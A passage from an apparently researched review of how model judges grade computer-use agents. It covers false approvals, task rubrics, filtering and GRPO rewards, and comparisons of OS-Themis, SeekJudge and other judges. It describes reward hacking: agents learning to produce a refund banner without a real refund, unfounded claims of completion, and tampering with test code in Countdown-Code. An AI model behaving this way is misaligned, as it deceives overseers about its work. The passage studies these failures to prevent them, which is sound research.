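|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 46% | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
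| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

All 14 judges approved fewer failed runs with two steps. GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, and its overall accuracy rose from 60% to 74%. Most judges also missed slightly more successful runs.

Step 1 gives the judge no new information about the run, since step 2 also includes the task and first screenshot. The judge therefore approves fewer failures because it makes better use of evidence it already had. This is some of the clearest evidence that judges often approve failures they could have caught. The agent's persuasive language can't be the main cause of these false approvals, because the researchers left the agent's text out of the judge's input.

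Extra computation alone didn't have the same effect. On VisualWebArena, a judge that reasoned step by step approved 53% of failed runs, and a majority vote over several verdicts only reduced this to 52%. Voting can't help much when a judge is wrong about half the time on each failed run. The figure was 47% with rubrics people wrote for that benchmark and 29% with self-grounded verification.

Feedback from the two-step judge also helped agents more during a run. On VisualWebArena, it raised an agent's success rate from 45% to 54%, while feedback from the ordinary judge raised it to 46%.

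### Rubrics fitted to the task

A judge's description of success can be too general to catch a specific mistake. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to add text at the top of a note but put it below the existing text. Two judges saw the text and approved the run, although the screenshots showed that it was in the wrong place.

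For the researchers' system, AdaptRubric, Claude Opus 4.6 studied 232 labelled phone runs before the test and wrote rubrics for eight types of task, such as creating something, deleting something or sending a message. For each new task, a model selects the matching rubric and can add up to two items based on the user's exact words. In the note example, an added item would require the text to be at the top. The judge then receives the combined rubric and up to ten screenshots.

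AdaptRubric was 86.7% accurate on 1,409 runs, averaged over eight models. Two earlier judges, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis, reached 85.0% and 82.7%. The paper's headline gain of 3.6 points in F1 is over the average of these two. The gain over ZeroGUI, the better of the two, is 1.7 points.

Almost all of this gain comes from phone and web tasks, where AdaptRubric's accuracy was about five points higher than ZeroGUI's. On the three desktop systems, the difference was less than half a point. Some of the runs used to write the rubrics came from AndroidWorld, as did the phone tasks in the test, so the phone result may overstate how well the rubrics work on unfamiliar tasks.

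With Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models tested, removing both parts of AdaptRubric's rubric lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 81.5%. Removing only the task-specific items lowered it by 2 points. ZeroGUI's judge scored 84.8% with the same model and no such rubric, so much of the full rubric's 5.4-point gain brings AdaptRubric up to the level of a well-written general prompt.

### Invented requirements

A model that writes its own standard can add conditions the user never set. If asked to write a rubric for the refund on order 1047, it might require the agent to send a confirmation email, because shops usually do. An agent that made the correct refund would then fail for not sending an email nobody requested, even if the judge read all the evidence correctly.

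Xiong and colleagues try to prevent this by limiting what the model can add. It may add up to two items or none, and each must be based on an explicit phrase, value or condition in the user's instruction. VeriCUA's rule against adding conditions after inspecting an app serves the same purpose. AdaptRubric's overall accuracy doesn't show how often its rubrics still contain invented requirements, because a rubric that catches more failures could also reject more good runs.

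It can be hard to tell an invented requirement from a reasonable demand for evidence. Andrade and colleagues describe tasks in which the user wants the cheapest product of a certain type. An agent searches for the product and buys the first result. The benchmark's script passes the run, but the two-step judge rejects it because the agent never checked that the product was the cheapest.

The user asked for the cheapest product but didn't ask the agent to sort the list. If a screenshot shows that every alternative costs more, a judge that fails the run for not sorting has added a requirement. If no screenshot shows the other prices, the judge has good reason not to approve the run, but it has no proof of failure. A judge that can answer "unknown" can distinguish these cases. The judges in this experiment had to choose between success, partial success and failure, and the researchers counted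 partial success as failure.

A rubric that takes every requirement from the user's request avoids many invented conditions, but it also misses conditions the user doesn't mention. In the example of the forbidden refund on day 45, such a rubric would fail an agent that correctly refuses and pass one that breaks the shop's policy by granting the refund.

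## What does an agent learn from a judge that misses evidence?

A judge that passes a run containing a forbidden refund gives that run the wrong label. If a developer trains the agent on that label, the agent will tend to make more forbidden refunds.

A judge's verdicts can change an agent's behaviour in two ways. In filtering, which rejection fine-tuning uses, a model imitates only the runs that the judge approves. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times and the judge's verdicts become rewards. Training then makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely and those in the other attempts less likely. In both methods, a failed run that the judge approves affects training in the same way as a successful one.

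### Training on approved runs

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and succeeds in 200 of them. Two judges each recognise 80% of the successes but have different false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Successes kept | Failures kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 160 | 200 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |

The first judge grades 76% of the runs correctly, but most of the runs it keeps for training are failures. These are mostly failures that look like successes. A judge that sees the shop's pages but not its refund table will reject a run in which the agent never requested the refund, but keep runs like order 1047, which end with a "Refund submitted" banner and no refund. A model trained on such runs learns to stop when the banner appears, without checking that the refund went through.

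In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested using judges to filter 15,110 phone runs for training. They fine-tuned two small agents, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on all the runs and, separately, on the runs that each of three judges approved. Training on all the runs made both agents worse at AndroidWorld's tasks. Training on the runs approved by the researchers' own judge, OS-Themis, improved the agents by 6.9 and 5.0 percentage points, clearly more than training on the runs approved by either of the other judges.

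OS-Themis also made the fewest false approvals in a separate test on 1,409 labelled runs, in which all three judges used the same large model. Based on the published figures, the false positive rates were about 6% for OS-Themis, 12% for a version of ZeroGUI's judge that saw only the last two screenshots, and 34% for DigiRL's judge. DigiRL's judge checks screens one at a time and approves the run as soon as one seems to meet the goal, so each extra screen adds a chance of approving a failed run. The fine-tuning result fits these rates, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false approvals because the three filters also keep different numbers and kinds of runs.

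Even a precise filter may let through enough bad examples to matter. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) describes an environment where a model can either solve a maths problem or tamper with the program that tests its answer. Models learned to tamper when as few as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained tampering, and the behaviour came back during later reinforcement learning. Of the runs that the second judge in the table approves, 20% are failures. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because tampering works on many problems, while many failed runs contain mistakes that don't earn approval on other tasks. An unfounded claim of success is closer to tampering, since an agent can make one at the end of any task.

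### Rewards within a group

The training experiments of Li and colleagues, like most of those below, use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward Rᵢ becomes an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

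Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a refund and two succeed. A correct judge gives rewards with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. A judge that also approves two of the failures gives rewards with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5.

| Attempts | Advantage, judged correctly | Advantage, two failures approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 real successes | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 2 failures that look complete | −0.58 | +1.00 |
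| 4 other failures | −0.58 | −1.00 |

The two false approvals change the advantage of every attempt in the group. The real successes get a smaller positive advantage, and the four attempts still marked as failures get a larger negative one. If one of those four ended with an honest statement that the refund hadn't gone through, training discourages that response more strongly than it would have with a correct judge.

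A single false approval does the most damage on tasks the agent can't yet do. If all eight attempts fail and the judge wrongly approves one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If the judge approves all eight, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

### Does a bad judge only slow learning down?

Li and colleagues argue that what matters for the expected update is the difference between the judge's recall, ρ, and its false positive rate, α. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is

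pρ + (1 − p)α = α + (ρ − α)p

Any increase in p therefore raises the expected reward by ρ − α times that increase. With a recall of 0.8, this factor is 0.75 if the judge's false positive rate is 5% and 0.55 if it is 25%. The second judge gives a weaker signal, but the expected reward still rises as real success becomes more likely.

Li and colleagues use this result to justify giving up some recall for fewer false approvals. OS-Themis includes a reviewer that looks for requirements its other components haven't checked. Adding the reviewer lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%, while the published figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 15% to 6%. The difference between the two rates, ρ − α, rose only slightly, from about 74 to 76 points.

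The formula assumes that the judge approves every kind of failure at the same rate, but missing evidence makes the rates differ. Suppose 20% of an agent's refund attempts succeed, 25% fail but still reach the "Refund submitted" banner, and 55% fail without reaching it. The judge sees only the banner. It approves 80% of the attempts that reach the banner and none of the others, so its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 25%, as in the first row of the filtering example.

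With this judge, the expected reward rises by 0.8 whether the agent turns an open failure into a real refund or into an empty banner. Training will push the agent towards whichever is easier to reach. The result can be deceptive inflation, where the agent's work looks better to the judge than it is. The judge's error rate can also change during training, even if the judge stays the same. If empty banners grow to 50% of attempts while real successes stay at 20%, the false positive rate doubles to 50%.

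A judge that can see the refund table but sometimes ignores it is less harmful than one that can't see it. If the judge approves 80% of real refunds and 40% of banners that appear without a refund, the agent's average reward is still twice as high for a real refund.

### Three judges with the same evidence

Wang and colleagues trained four versions of UI-TARS-7B-SFT, an agent that operates phones, on 553 easy AndroidWorld tasks generated from 38 templates. Each version made eight attempts at each task. One got its rewards from the benchmark's official checker, which inspects the phone's state. The other three got theirs from the simple judge described earlier, run on a different model for each version. The judges received screenshots and actions, but not the agent's reasoning. The official checker then scored all four trained agents.

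| Source of the reward | Accuracy against human labels | Success on easy tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Training with the more accurate judge produced the better agent, and the two equally accurate judges produced agents that tied at the end of training. This fits the claim that judge quality predicts training results, but the comparison covers only four rewards. The reported computing time also implies only one training run per reward, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gaps.

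Accuracy probably explains only part of the checker's large lead. The checker was only 2.4 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but the agent trained on its verdicts did 9.2 points better on the easy tasks. The checker also supplied the test scores, so that agent learned exactly what the test rewards, including the checker's mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore treat its result as an upper bound.

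As judges, GPT-5.2 and Qwen made different kinds of error. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%, so GPT-5.2 rewarded fewer failures. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 as judge was ahead at the best checkpoint, but on the full set of tasks it led by only about five attempts out of 348, and the lead had disappeared by the end of training. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that precision is important.

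Across 30 combinations of judge design and model, a judge's precision had a rank correlation of zero with how well it reproduced the human ranking of agents, while its F1 score had a correlation of 0.90. A judge that wrongly passes a similar share of every agent's failures can still put the agents in roughly the right order, but in training it would reward those failures.

### OS-Themis as a reward

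Li and colleagues changed both the judge's evidence and its design. Their judge, OS-Themis, picks out the steps that matter for the task and checks each against the screenshots before and after the action, the action itself and the agent's notes. A reviewer then asks for further checks, and a final model call gives the verdict. They compared OS-Themis with ZeroGUI's judge, which saw the last two screenshots, and with SEAgent, a model trained as a judge.

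They trained two agents on 96 phone tasks and tested them on AndroidWorld, using its official checkers.

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI's judge, 235-billion-parameter model | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8-billion-parameter model | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235-billion-parameter model | 51.3% | 54.7% |

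OS-Themis with the small model produced better agents than ZeroGUI's judge with a model almost 30 times larger. Model size therefore can't explain OS-Themis's advantage, but the experiment doesn't show whether its access to earlier screens or its step-by-step checking was responsible. The differences are also small, since five points on AndroidWorld is about six tasks.

In a longer trial with 1,024 training tasks, the 4B agent reached 55.6%, 10.3 points higher than without training. This shows that an agent can keep improving on rewards from OS-Themis. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the trial with another judge, so we can't tell whether other judges would have done worse.

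### Can a judge beat the official checker?

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SeekJudge* that training with their judge produced better agents than training with the official checkers, even though those checkers also scored the tests. They trained two agents separately on three sets of OSWorld tasks, which covered the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Each set had 12 to 24 training tasks and a similar number of new test tasks.

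SeekJudge uses only the recording. It first summarizes each step in a few lines of text, based on the action and the screenshots around it. One component reads this timeline, picks a screenshot that might answer an open question, and queries another component about that image alone. CUAJudge, a judge it was compared with, reads many screenshots together. The official checkers inspect the state of the machine and its apps.

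| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, new tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Official checkers | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge's average lead over the checkers was 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15 estimated from only three pairs of repeated runs. SeekJudge was ahead in five of the six combinations of agent and task type.

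This doesn't mean that a recording is better evidence than the machine's state. The checkers give a reward of 1 or 0, whereas SeekJudge gives a graded score and adds or subtracts a little for individual steps. When all eight attempts fail, the checkers give them all the same reward and the agent learns nothing, but SeekJudge can still give a higher reward to the attempt that came closest. SeekJudge also converts its scores into a reward with a small program that Wan and colleagues fitted to about 1,000 runs labelled by the official checkers, an adjustment the other two judges didn't have.

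Wan and colleagues tested both advantages on one agent's Impress tasks, where SeekJudge had its largest lead. The agent reached 30.4% when trained with the checkers and 38.8% with the full SeekJudge reward. It reached 35.9% when SeekJudge gave only yes-or-no rewards, and 36.5% when the program that converts the scores was built without any of the agent's runs. So neither advantage seems to explain the whole lead, although these are single training runs on 23 test tasks.

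This result may differ from that of Wang and colleagues, whose official checker did much better, because they drew most of their easy test tasks from the templates used in training. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, too, agents trained on the checkers' verdicts did better on the training tasks, with an average success rate of 51% against 44% for agents trained with SeekJudge. The checker-trained agents may have learned what those particular tasks required without becoming much better at new ones.

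### Approval can rise faster than success

Wan and colleagues also had the official checkers score every training attempt by Qwen3-VL-8B, regardless of which judge supplied the reward. This shows whether the agent was improving at the tasks or only at getting the judge's approval. The table gives the changes over 75 training steps, in percentage points.

| Reward | Rise in approval by the reward's own judge | Rise in success by the official checkers | Unconfirmed rise |
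|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

CUAJudge approved fewer attempts than the checkers at first, but almost 18 points more by the end. A developer who watched only its verdicts would have thought the agent was improving rapidly. OS-Themis had the smallest rise in approvals that the checkers didn't confirm, but its agent improved no more than CUAJudge's did. OS-Themis approved far fewer attempts than the checkers throughout, so it probably failed to reward many real successes.

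Some of CUAJudge's errors came from failing to use evidence it had. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues chose 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always gave the judge that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered the judge's precision from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't have this effect, so the content of the other screenshots, rather than the longer input, seems to have lowered precision.

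The unconfirmed rise can include valid solutions that the checkers wrongly reject, so it isn't a count of false claims. When people rechecked 71 runs on which another judge and the official rules disagreed, without knowing which verdict was which, they sided with the judge on 48. A judge can also approve an attempt in which the agent said nothing untrue. SeekJudge labels false claims of completion when it scores individual steps, but Wan and colleagues don't report a trend in that label. None of these experiments measured whether agents made more false claims as training went on.

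### Changing only the evidence

To measure how missing evidence affects an agent, researchers would have to train it twice with the same judge and change only what the judge sees. Among these computer-use agents, the closest case is the earlier comparison with ZeroGUI's judge, where the trained agent did slightly worse if the judge had seen its responses. None of the training experiments described here changed only whether the judge saw stored state. Cui and colleagues' judge, which can inspect the machine, has also supplied training rewards, but according to Wan and colleagues, the comparisons were only with other model judges or an untrained agent.

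An older robotics experiment did vary how much of a run the reward was based on. *PixL2R* (2020) trained a model to score a robot's behaviour from images and a description of the task, and added that score to a hand-designed reward. The robot learned about as efficiently when the model scored only the last image instead of the whole sequence. The hand-designed reward may have made up for what the last image left out. The paper warns that using only the last image could work much worse on tasks whose outcome it doesn't fully show. A refund that appears only in a database is a similar case.
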